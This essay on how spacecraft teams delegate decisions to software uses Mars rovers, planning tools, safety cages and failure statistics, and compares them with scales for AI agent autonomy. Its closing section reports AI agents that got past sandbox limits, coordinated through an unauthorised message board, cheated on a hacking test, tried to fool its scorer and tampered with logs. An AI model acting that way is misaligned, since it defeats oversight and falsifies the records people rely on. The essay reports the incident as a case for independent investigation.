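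Ordinary code tests also reveal less about a neural network than about a program built from rules. The 2022 edition of NASA's software engineering requirements requires projects to test safety-critical code until they have exercised every decision in it and every condition within each decision. In a rule-based program, this can expose an untested branch. A neural network performs nearly the same multiplications and additions on every picture, so a few pictures may exercise all its code without showing how it will handle the next one.

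Engineers can instead measure how often the model is right, but this takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 uses, they would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. ECSS cites a typical aviation requirement of less than one catastrophe in a billion flight hours. Showing this with the same confidence would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe.

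The trials must also resemble the conditions the model will work in. ECSS stresses that good results on new data are meaningful only if those data come from the same range of conditions as the training data. Astrobee's network halved the planner's work around familiar obstacles but did not help around unfamiliar ones. A rover that travels to new places will keep encountering terrain that is missing from its training data.

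Data are also scarce for planetary missions. The most useful examples for a slip model would be drives over dangerous sand, which careful teams avoid. Engineers can produce artificial data instead. *MARTIAN* (2026) presents a program that turns orbital maps into labelled images of Mars as seen from a flying vehicle, for training navigation software. Early trials on real images went well, but its developers say they still need to study how the results carry over to other landing sites.

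### The safety cage

ECSS asks engineers to consider first whether they need a learned model, and advises against one where equations already describe the problem. Its handbook does not cover software that could cause a catastrophe, such as a death, if no other safeguard is in place. ECSS ranks the loss of a robotic mission one grade less severe, so a project could in principle use the handbook for software that could cause such a loss.

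For the software it covers, ECSS recommends that the team list each way the model could fail, including wrong, missing or late outputs, and trace the effect on the rest of the spacecraft. The team then builds a "safety cage" around the model, using conventional software or hardware to block dangerous outputs.

ECSS gives the example of a Moon lander that uses a learned model to estimate its height. Firing the engines too early wastes fuel, and firing them too late causes a crash. The cage could run a conventional height calculation alongside the model and, if the two answers conflict, use a fixed rule to choose between them. It could also check whether each new sensor reading resembles the training data.

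Limits placed on a learned model's output could fail the way Hakuto-R's software did when it rejected a correct altimeter reading. ECSS acknowledges that such limits can be too tight as well as too loose, but there is no general formula for setting them. Engineers have to know whether the model or the check on it is more likely to be wrong in each situation.

ECSS also advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML." Two networks trained on similar pictures may well make the same mistake, so their agreement would be weak evidence that either was right.

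Projects do not have to follow any of this guidance. ECSS wrote in 2024 that ESA and other space agencies had no finished standards for engineering and approving AI, and that each project had to set its own. A chart from ECSS (2025) now includes a standard for verifying machine-learning software. ESA has also set up a project to extend the handbook, with trials on camera navigation, Earth observation and faults in satellite telemetry.

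A safety cage works best when an answer is easier to check than to find. Astrobee's planner could check every point of the network's path against a list of obstacles. A rover's conventional software has no such list for firm ground and cannot confirm that a patch of sand will bear the rover's weight until the wheels are on it. Letting a learned model add to the keep-out zones that people draw around sand would therefore be safer than letting it remove them.

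## How mission teams share decisions with their machines

The people who draw Perseverance's keep-out zones must also agree on where the rover should go. Hundreds of operators from different disciplines help run a Mars rover, according to *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021), and they have a fixed time to settle each plan. Historians and field researchers have studied how such teams divide decisions among themselves and with their software.

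### Flying the lunar module through a computer

*Digital Apollo* (2008), by the MIT historian David Mindell, covers the design and use of the Apollo computers in the 1960s and early 1970s, based on archives and interviews. Many of the astronauts were test pilots who wanted to fly the spacecraft themselves, while some engineers expected the computer to do most of the flying. Mindell argues that the two groups negotiated how to divide the work between crew and computer over years of design, and that programmers then built the result into the software.

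The computer could in principle have flown the lunar module to the surface, but on all six landings the commander took over for the last part of the descent. Even during this "manual" flying, moving the control stick only sent a request to the computer, which worked out how to fire the thrusters.

In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), Mindell extends the argument to aircraft, drones, Mars rovers and undersea vehicles, some of which he had worked with. He argues that people are still involved in the work of machines that others call autonomous, though they may be far away or have done their part long before. OSIRIS-REx fits this description well, because people had drawn its map of dangerous ground months earlier.

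The trouble with this argument is that it applies to every machine, because every program has an author. Whether anyone can still step in matters at least as much as who wrote the rules. People wrote all the rules that the DART rendezvous spacecraft followed in 2005, but nobody could send it a command when it began to waste its fuel.

### Exploring through a rover

William Clancey, a computer scientist who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, observed the scientists on the Spirit and Opportunity mission at JPL in 2004 and later interviewed them for *Working on Mars* (2012). NASA had promoted the rovers as "robotic geologists". Clancey objects that the geologists were the people on Earth, and the rovers were the instruments they explored with. His case is strongest for these two rovers, which seldom chose their own paths. It is weaker for Perseverance's driving but still holds for its science,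 since even AEGIS ranks rocks by criteria scientists set.

Janet Vertesi, a sociologist, joined the same mission in the late 2000s. Her article *Seeing like a Rover* draws on more than two years of fieldwork with the team. In her book of the same title, she describes how team members negotiate over what to photograph, then process the pictures and use them to reach agreement. For example, a geologist can process an image to bring out different kinds of surface, which gives colleagues something specific to accept or dispute.

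The team also had a formal way of agreeing on plans. In a review of Vertesi's *Seeing Like a Rover*, Mazzotti highlights the daily meeting where each member had to say they were "happy" with the plan before the rover could move. This was a real test because scientists mainly wanted data and engineers mainly wanted the rover to survive. The team had a set procedure for anyone who was not happy. As Mazzotti points out, Vertesi chose to study ordinary days instead of a crisis. Her evidence is therefore better on how the team kept its consensus than on what happened when it broke down.

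Zara Mirmalek studied the mission's working hours for *Making Time on Mars* (2020) through fieldwork at JPL in 2004, when the staff lived on Mars time. A sol is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so a shift that started at 8 a.m. would, 18 sols later, start at about 8 p.m. Mirmalek describes how the mission organised its clocks and schedules around Mars but left workers largely on their own to cope with tiredness and with families still living on Earth time.

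The mission could not keep this up once the rovers outlived their planned 90 sols. Barrett, Bass and colleagues (2009) explain in *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* that the team moved to weekday shifts on Earth time and planned up to three sols at once. A rover could then drive only once per shift, because the team had to see where it had ended up before planning another drive. As a result, the rovers did less each week.

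### A plan that somebody has to defend

During the main mission, the team had 19.5 hours each sol to study the latest data and prepare the next commands. The scientists asked for more observations than a rover could make, so that none of its time or power would go to waste. A specialist called the Tactical Activity Planner then turned their requests into a plan that obeyed the safety rules. Engineers at Ames and JPL had built the planner's tool, MAPGEN, which ran only on Earth.

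MAPGEN combined an older plan editor from JPL, which could display a plan and point out problems but not fix them, with an older planning program from Ames that could reason about constraints. In *MAPGEN*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues give the example of a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. The old editor would let a user put it at 11:00 and then report an error. MAPGEN stopped the picture at 10:30 however far the user dragged it. The software also moved other activities out of the way and added supporting ones, such as switching on the rover's computer for a drive.

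Users could also ask it to do the planning, in three degrees:

| Command | What the person chose | What MAPGEN chose |
|---|---|---|
| Plan all | Nothing beyond the requests and their priorities | Which observations to include, and when |
| Plan selected goals | Which observations to add next | Where they would fit |
| Place selected goals | One activity and its approximate time | The nearest time that obeyed the rules |

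According to *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, "plan all" produced plans that included nearly as many observations as possible. But people rarely used it. The Tactical Activity Planner had to present the plan at a meeting, answer criticism from scientists and engineers, and sign it off, and a plan generated all at once was too hard to explain. Most users added a few observations at a time, so that they understood each step and had a complete plan ready at almost any moment.

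MAPGEN also lacked some of the information it needed. A scientist could have it schedule a reading between 10:00 and 15:00, but couldn't specify that noon would be best. Its rules required three pictures of the atmosphere to be at least 30 minutes apart, but didn't include the preference for a wider spacing. So a plan could satisfy every rule and still disappoint the scientists.

When MAPGEN could not fit something into the plan, it could list the smallest set of constraints that conflicted. During planning, that list might contain hundreds of items, and only the developers used it, for debugging. Bresina and colleagues call the need for better explanations the project's clearest lesson. They were working on summaries about a tenth as long, which could still leave a hurried user with dozens of items to read.

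### From planner to adviser

NASA researchers who study how people use computers watched the mission's planning for 90 days, and their findings shaped the tools for the next Mars missions. *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* (Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues, 2006) explains that users needed almost complete control over where activities went in the plan, and that activities that moved for no visible reason unsettled them. MAPGEN had enforced consistency in every plan, but users also needed to be able to break a rule, because the team sometimes waived one for a good reason and sometimes found a mistake in the software's model.

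In the new design, the planner listed the conflicts in a plan and tried to explain them, but did not fix them until the user clicked "Fix Violations". It then marked every activity it had moved, and the user could undo the changes. Bresina and Morris (2007) say in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* that lessons from MAPGEN also influenced the planning tool for Curiosity.

The Spirit and Opportunity team found a simpler way to save time. At first, planning one sol's activities took up to four hours. After months of experience, the team began each day with a spreadsheet of the usual blocks of work, and often planned as many as three sols in less than 45 minutes. Barrett and colleagues say that the team then usually needed MAPGEN only to check the plan. They also report that the team drew up its staff rota by hand, although software for this existed, because doing so showed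 the team where it needed to train more people.

Ai-Chang and colleagues say MAPGEN let engineers build more complex plans, with more science, in less time than they otherwise could have. That may well be true, but they helped build MAPGEN and give no figures for a team working without it. The spreadsheet's success suggests that much of the time saved later came from engineers knowing the rovers better.

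Perseverance's planning tool on Earth, COCPIT, descends from this work. NASA's *COCPIT Mars Perseverance Rover* traces it to software from the Ames group that designed the adviser. COCPIT has its own automatic planner, Copilot. Hazelrig and colleagues say it uses the same algorithms as the planner on the rover. Operators had used Copilot since landing, so they had time to get used to how it behaved before the onboard planner took over.

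Operators cannot undo what the rover does on Mars, and they now approve a plan without knowing its exact timing. The team first expected to have to simulate every way a sol might unfold, but it settled for simulating the most likely one and reacting to problems that occur. Hazelrig and colleagues argue that this is usually enough, because dependencies between activities, heating needs and permitted times leave the rover few ways to arrange its day, and other safeguards protect it if it does something unexpected.

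### What new software has to get past

Spacecraft software has to pass several institutional checks before anyone uses it, whereas users of a tool on Earth can ignore a feature they dislike.

NASA grades new technology on a scale of nine technology readiness levels. At level 1, researchers have observed a basic principle; at level 6, engineers have tested a prototype in realistic conditions; and at level 9, the system has worked on a real mission. Project teams normally want a new component to reach level 6 by the preliminary design review, where a board judges whether the design is sound enough for the project to continue.

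Amini and colleagues argue that this scale is much better suited to a camera detector than to autonomous software. A laboratory can reproduce the conditions a detector will meet, but autonomous software affects the whole spacecraft and the work of its operators. By 2007, for example, CASPER had controlled EO-1 for years, which would put it near the top of the scale. To run a rover, it would have needed a new model of the vehicle and newly trained operators, so its grade from orbit would have been of little use in predicting its performance on Mars.

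NASA also sorts its missions into four risk classes. Class A, for the most important and expensive missions, tolerates the least risk, while Class D includes many small missions and experiments. The same program may therefore be acceptable on one spacecraft and not on another. Teams that compete for a mission have another reason to avoid novelty, because reviewers may mark it down as a risk. Amini and colleagues say this pushes engineers towards designs that have already flown. Even the team behind Dragonfly, an ambitious plan to fly a rotorcraft on Titan, planned its basic mission without science that takes advantage of unexpected opportunities.

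Fear of blame may also make managers cautious about new software. After Mars Polar Lander and DART failed, investigators reviewed the decisions that had led to each failure, but no board investigates the observations that a cautious team never made. Managers can therefore expect to answer for approving new software if the spacecraft is lost, but not for the science they give up little by little when they refuse it. This is an inference from how NASA investigates accidents, since none of these studies asked managers about their motives. However, Amini and colleagues want mission reviews to start counting the risk of leaving new technology out.

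### Two ways round

Mission teams can get around these checks by flying a mission whose purpose is to test the technology, as NASA did with Deep Space 1 and ESA with OPS-SAT. A failure then matters much less, but later missions may not adopt the technology, as Amini and colleagues say of Remote Agent. Some benefits are unplanned, such as the phone processor that Perseverance inherited from the Ingenuity demonstration.

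The other way is to send the software to a spacecraft that has already done its main job. Less is at risk by then, and the operators know how the vehicle behaves. CASPER reached EO-1 this way, and AEGIS reached Opportunity. Amini and colleagues want NASA to do this on every extended mission.

Each successive rover that received AEGIS began using it sooner after landing, as should happen with software that has already worked on earlier missions.

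Because Perseverance's planner arrived late, it had less of the mission left to improve, but the delay also gave the team an established method to return to. When the planner took control, JPL gave it the highest rating for open risk, while the fixed schedule had decades of use behind it. The team wrote down in advance what would make it switch back. It would tolerate one ten-hour planning day at the start, but would reconsider if several plans in a row each took more than eight hours for a single sol. Almost any odd heating behaviour would probably have sent the team back to fixed schedules. By March 2025, the team rated the two methods as equally risky.

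### Culture or caution?

In 1980 a study group led by the astronomer Carl Sagan told NASA that its use of computer science and machine intelligence had been "conservative and unimaginative". Amini and colleagues made much the same complaint 40 years later and blamed NASA's culture for holding autonomy back.

Managers were arguably right to be careful. Even Amini and colleagues concede that NASA flew successful missions for decades without much autonomy. Advocates of autonomy had also promised too much. Sagan's group predicted that automated mission control could cut operating costs to 1% of their 1975 level by 2000, but costs had not fallen anywhere near that far even by 2020. Advocates can answer that NASA never built the system, but managers still had reason to doubt later forecasts.

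In 2007, AEGIS was approved for Spirit and Opportunity, but CASPER, the riskier of the two, was not. This favours caution about risk as the explanation over a culture of general hostility to autonomy, which should have blocked both systems.

MAPGEN is an even better test because a bad plan on Earth posed no danger and only took time to fix, yet people still avoided "plan all". They were not hostile to automation, since they used MAPGEN's other functions every day and avoided only the command whose results they could not explain to their colleagues. Some of what looks like cultural resistance may therefore have been a reasonable response to software that did not fit the job.

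Culture is a better explanation for delays with cheap, proven software. AEGIS had worked on Opportunity before Curiosity landed, and a mistake would have done little harm, yet Curiosity went without it for almost four years. But even this delay may have come from a lack of money or time. Hazelrig and colleagues quote an engineers' saying that a spacecraft without a problem gets no money, and one with a problem leaves no time.

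How much caution is worth depends on what autonomy would add. Amini and colleagues cite a trial on Earth in which a more independent rover finished its work in 80% fewer sols. On Mars, Perseverance's planner seems to have added something like 10%. Suppose that a planner will raise a rover's remaining scientific output by 10%, but has a probability p of destroying the rover on its first day. The expected output, compared with carrying on as before, is:

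1.1 × (1 − p)

This is greater than 1 as long as p is below about 9%. Probably no manager would accept a risk close to that. Some of this caution is justified, because nobody could have estimated p reliably in advance, and losing a rover also ends work whose value isn't captured by counting observations. But the gap between 9% and the risk managers would accept is so wide that they could have been right to be cautious and still have demanded more safety than the science alone would justify.

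## What the record can say about delegating authority to machines

Managers have mostly decided one mission at a time how much to leave to a spacecraft. Amini and colleagues want NASA to decide part of this for all missions. They propose deadlines by which planetary missions must carry more autonomy, and a date from which NASA would expect new missions to work from goals instead of timed commands. Teams competing for a mission would get a cost incentive for including autonomous software, and NASA would pay for a testbed in space, possibly made of small satellites, for testing it.

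Amini and colleagues base part of their case on cost. NASA's science missions spent $2.4 billion on operations over ten years, so running them 20% more efficiently would have freed $480 million. The 20% is an illustration, and they want an independent study to find the real figure. They also say experience supports the 1980 forecast of a 99% cut in operating costs, but by Chien's figures even EO-1 cut them by only a little over half. Nesnas and colleagues expect autonomous missions to cost more to operate at first and less once the methods become standard.

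Nesnas and colleagues propose a test flight to a near-Earth asteroid. Given only general goals, a spacecraft of less than 180 kg would travel there, work out the asteroid's shape and spin, choose a landing site, land and move about. People would watch and could change the goals. An asteroid's gravity is so weak that the spacecraft could abandon a landing and try again, and it would send back enough data for engineers to trace its decisions. The flight would give the software a record at modest cost, though it is harder to say how much that record would be worth on Europa.

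### Too little trust and too much

Two of the researchers who separated self-sufficiency from self-directedness returned to the subject in a 2013 essay by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. The essay defines under-reliance as not letting a machine do what it is able to do, and over-trust as letting it do more than it can. As an example of under-reliance, the researchers write that NASA's early Mars rovers could not fully use their abilities because engineers feared the cost of a failure.

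The driving record only partly supports this. Spirit and Opportunity drove so much more slowly when they steered themselves that even a team that fully trusted the software would have had good reason to leave it off. Opportunity's drive into a sand ripple without a slip check illustrates over-trust better than the rovers' ordinary days illustrate under-reliance.

Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that a machine changes a job rather than simply replacing the person who did it. People then have to set goals for the machine, watch it and coordinate with it. They soon use any gain in efficiency to do more, a pattern Bradshaw and colleagues call the law of stretched systems. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, criticize armed forces on the same grounds for buying automation to save on staff and training.

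Perseverance's planner fits this well. Operators had to learn new skills, and the rover soon spent the energy it saved on extra work, as intended for a science mission. EO-1 is a counterexample, because its software reduced both the operators' work and annual costs. Much of the difference is probably due to the satellite's fairly predictable orbits and repetitive job.

### The trouble with a single scale

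In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board advised the US Department of Defense to stop arguing about levels of autonomy. The board thought that grading vehicles by level drew attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operators worked together. It attributed many of these grading schemes to misreadings of Sheridan's early work for NASA, which had only offered words for describing who was doing what at a given moment. The board also found that the armed forces were making too little use of autonomous functions that already worked, such as automatic landing and returning to base when the radio link failed.

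The board's main objection was that a vehicle can operate at several levels of autonomy at once. Perseverance is an example, though not one the board gave. In one afternoon, the rover may hold a communication session at a time set on Earth (E2 on the ECSS scale), stop when its wheels slip too much (E3) and rearrange the rest of its day (E4). A single grade for the whole rover would not show which decisions people had delegated.

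Bradshaw and colleagues add that the steps cannot always be ranked, since a machine can be low in self-sufficiency and high in self-directedness. The DART rendezvous craft of 2005 was such a machine, because it could neither navigate properly nor receive commands.

The board wanted designers to replace levels with a statement of which decisions the computer should make and which a person should make, for each phase of a mission and each person in the chain of command. It also wanted them to state the tradeoffs of each choice. For example, software that finds the best answer in familiar situations may perform badly in unexpected ones. ECSS already does something similar by requiring that operators can switch each autonomous function on or off separately.

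Even so, a coarse scale may suit regulators better than designers. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of AI agents that organisations build for themselves, says the levels of driving automation helped provide a basis for regulation.

### Levels that a designer chooses

An AI agent is a program, built around one or more AI models, that carries out requests by taking actions such as searching the web or editing files. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the user's role.

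| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, while the user plans and directs the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the user, who can take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or needs consent for an important action |
| 5 | Observer | Works alone, while the user can only watch or switch it off |

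Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as the designer's decision, separate from its capabilities. A designer can require a powerful agent to ask before every step and let one that only does arithmetic run unattended. They propose that an outside body test each agent and certify the highest level at which it may work.

This answers part of the board's objection, because the levels describe the relationship between user and machine, not the machine's intelligence. But a certificate for the highest level would list only the observer role, so a user would still learn little from it about a machine like Perseverance. The rover's team on Earth are observers while it drives, with an off switch whose signal usually takes many minutes to arrive. They become approvers when the rover finds no permitted path and waits for help, and they are close to operators when they write its next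 plan.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that neither Feng and colleagues nor related work systematically explains how to move an agent up or down the scale. It also cites research on trust that found no single arrangement suits every use.

### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue against building systems at the top of the scale. They define a fully autonomous system as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits that people have set. They argue that the risk to people grows as users give up control. Errors build up over a chain of steps, actions that are safe one at a time can combine to do harm, and an agent that writes new code may find a way around a safeguard. They see no clear benefit from full autonomy and favour agents that leave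 people some control.

One precedent cited in discussions of delegating authority to machines comes from nuclear weapons rather than spaceflight. In 1980, computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think fully autonomous machines would help explain human intelligence or make up for human error, and that some expect large economic gains from AI that matches people across most tasks. They reply that people should keep some control of such AI too.

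Giving software a larger decision can reduce risk when people would be too slow to make it. Perseverance was much more likely to land safely at Jezero because it could choose its own landing spot. This only appears to contradict Feng and colleagues' claim about risk, since no people were in danger and nobody on Earth could have steered instead. They allow for a similar case, where the information is so complex that a user's involvement would introduce mistakes.

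Spaceflight provides less evidence about full autonomy as Mitchell and colleagues define it. Remote Agent and Perseverance's planner chose what to do and when, but from commands and activities that people had written. That puts them one level below the top of the scale in Mitchell and colleagues' paper, at the level where people decide what functions exist and the system decides which to use. Their history is therefore not evidence for or against a ban on the top level.

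The two AI scales can also rate the same program differently. An agent that writes and runs code while its user directs each step is at level 1 on Feng and colleagues' scale, yet it meets Mitchell and colleagues' criterion for full autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which surveys the competing scales, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but whether that is true depends on which scale is used.

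### What a clean record proves

Many people who disagree about how much authority a machine should have would accept that it should be given more after it succeeds with less. Flight heritage and the gradual introductions of AEGIS and Perseverance's planner rest on this idea. Simple arithmetic shows how much a run of successes can prove.

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance at 5%:

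(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, all n trials would succeed less than one time in twenty. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

| Clean record | n | Upper bound | What happened next |
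|---|---|---|---|
| Perseverance's landing by map | 1 | 95% per landing | It has not landed again |
| Ingenuity's flights without a crash | 71 | 4.1% per flight | Broke its blades on flight 72 |
| Onboard planner's sols without losing the rover | 700 | 0.43% per sol | Rover still working in 2026 |
| Remote Agent's runs on Earth without the deadlock | 3,000 | 0.1% per run | Froze on its second day in space |

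The first two bounds come from the exact equation because 3/n is a poor approximation for small n. The planner's record covers 700 sols, but a failure rate at its upper bound would still give a 95% chance of losing the rover at some point in the next 700. Counting schedules instead of sols does not change that risk. The planner made about 16 schedules a sol, or 11,200 in all, so the bound per schedule is 16 times lower, but each sol has 16 chances to fail.

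An upper bound is a pessimistic figure, not a best guess. Someone who starts with no idea of p, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, can calculate the chance that n clean trials will be followed by n more:

(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

For 700 sols this comes to almost exactly one half. The planner's engineers had far better grounds for confidence because they had analyzed the code and the rover had separate fault protection. For judging the risk of a rare disaster, such knowledge is much more useful than a few hundred days without trouble.

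The formula also assumes that the next trial will resemble the earlier ones, which stopped being true for Ingenuity when it reached smooth sand. Careful teams make this problem worse because they let a machine decide only where they expect it to work well, so its record comes mostly from easy cases.

New software raises the same difficulty. A strict count would reset n to zero after every update, which would be too harsh on Perseverance's planner, because its second release in 2024 presumably kept most of the first one's code. Sols run on the old software should still count, but at a discount that depends on what the update changed.

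Feng and colleagues face this problem with their certificates. A new tool or a new setting would invalidate a certificate, and the developer would have to reapply, though the process could be quicker after a minor update. The spacecraft record suggests caution about that quicker process. A changed setting contributed to the DART collision and a missing command to NEAR's loss of fuel, though both changes would have looked minor on an application form.

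A machine's success is a better argument for giving it more authority when the next step involves the same decision. As AEGIS progressed from picking rocks to firing the laser at them, the team could use each stage to check the choices that would matter in the next. Success at picking rocks would have been very weak evidence that the rover could manage its own battery.

### Where spacecraft and AI agents differ

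The following comparison is an inference from the missions. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Mitchell and colleagues take this position or base their arguments on spaceflight.

| | Planetary spacecraft | General-purpose AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Mostly commands that people wrote and tested | Often anything its tools allow, including new code |
| Testing | A written specification, but few trials in the real environment | Many quick trials, but no complete list of what users may ask |
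| Reversibility | Safe mode often buys time, but burnt fuel and crashes are final | A user can delete a draft but cannot recall a leaked secret |
| Copies | Usually one vehicle | Sometimes thousands at once, with the same flaws |
| Outside parties | Seldom any nearby | People and companies that never agreed to take part |
| Adversaries | Mainly cold, dust and radiation | People who try to hijack the agent |

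Testing does not clearly favour either AI agents or spacecraft. A laboratory can run an AI agent thousands of times in a day, which no Mars team can do with a landing. But running many copies also creates more chances to fail. If 1,000 agents each complete three tasks in a day without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1% per task, which still allows an average of three failures the next day. If the copies share a flaw, those failures may also happen together.

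When NASA accepts a risk to a rover, any loss falls mostly on its own mission. DART's collision with another satellite in 2005 was an exception. An agent with internet access, however, can harm outsiders during routine work. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that malicious people could instruct an agent to hand over its user's confidential data. No attacker played a part in the losses of Schiaparelli, Hakuto-R or Ingenuity, so those failures are weak evidence of how a machine behaves when somebody is trying to mislead it.

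The reason for delegating is different too. Spacecraft got their authority largely because a signal could not reach them in time. An agent in a data centre has no such delay, and could usually stop and ask. Letting it proceed without asking saves its user time and attention, a reason closer to the one for Perseverance's planner than to the one for automatic landing. However, an agent can also work so fast that nobody reads what it is doing, which recreates some of the delay. Feng and colleagues fear that users will then approve requests without looking at them.

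### Agents outside their limits

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI spent several days hacking Hugging Face. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's investigator, puts the number of agents at about 1,200 in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from other systems, but between 7 and 13 July they used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They then spent days trying to get the test's scoring program to accept their cheats,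 which included attempts to tamper with logs. At least one agent called the activity malicious and took no part.

The landers failed differently. Schiaparelli's software, for example, acted on a false estimate of the lander's height but took only actions that engineers had given it. The agents did things that no one had authorised, and no faulty sensor had misled them. Better sensors and more cross-checks, which investigators recommended after several lost landings, would not address this.

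The incident also weakens an assurance that the Defense Science Board gave in 2012. To calm fears of machines acting without control, the board wrote that an autonomous system's software limits by design what the computer may do. This describes Perseverance's planner well, because it has no command for changing a communication session. OpenAI had also set limits, but the agents got past them. About 17 months after Mitchell and colleagues published their paper, the agents came close to what the researchers meant by full autonomy, which is writing and running code beyond the limits people have set.

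It is also a problem for the idea that authority should grow with success. The 3/n rule requires an accurate count of failures. A lander cannot improve its record by altering its telemetry, but agents that try to deceive a scoring program and change logs could make failures look like successes. The 1,200 agents also shared their methods, so they were not 1,200 independent trials. A clean record can count in favor of such agents only if it is kept where they cannot alter it.

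The investigators spent six days in all at OpenAI, which could remove material from their report. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for deeper independent investigations of such incidents. These would examine which safeguards were active, whether a particular round of training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's fix would remove the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

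Spaceflight's failure boards have long asked similar questions, though their independence has varied. JPL, for example, investigated the loss of its own Mars Polar Lander. Engineers could often reproduce the failures these boards studied, an advantage that METR's investigators may lack. An AI agent may act differently each time it gets the same task, so investigators may have to run it many times to learn how often it misbehaves and whether a fix has worked.
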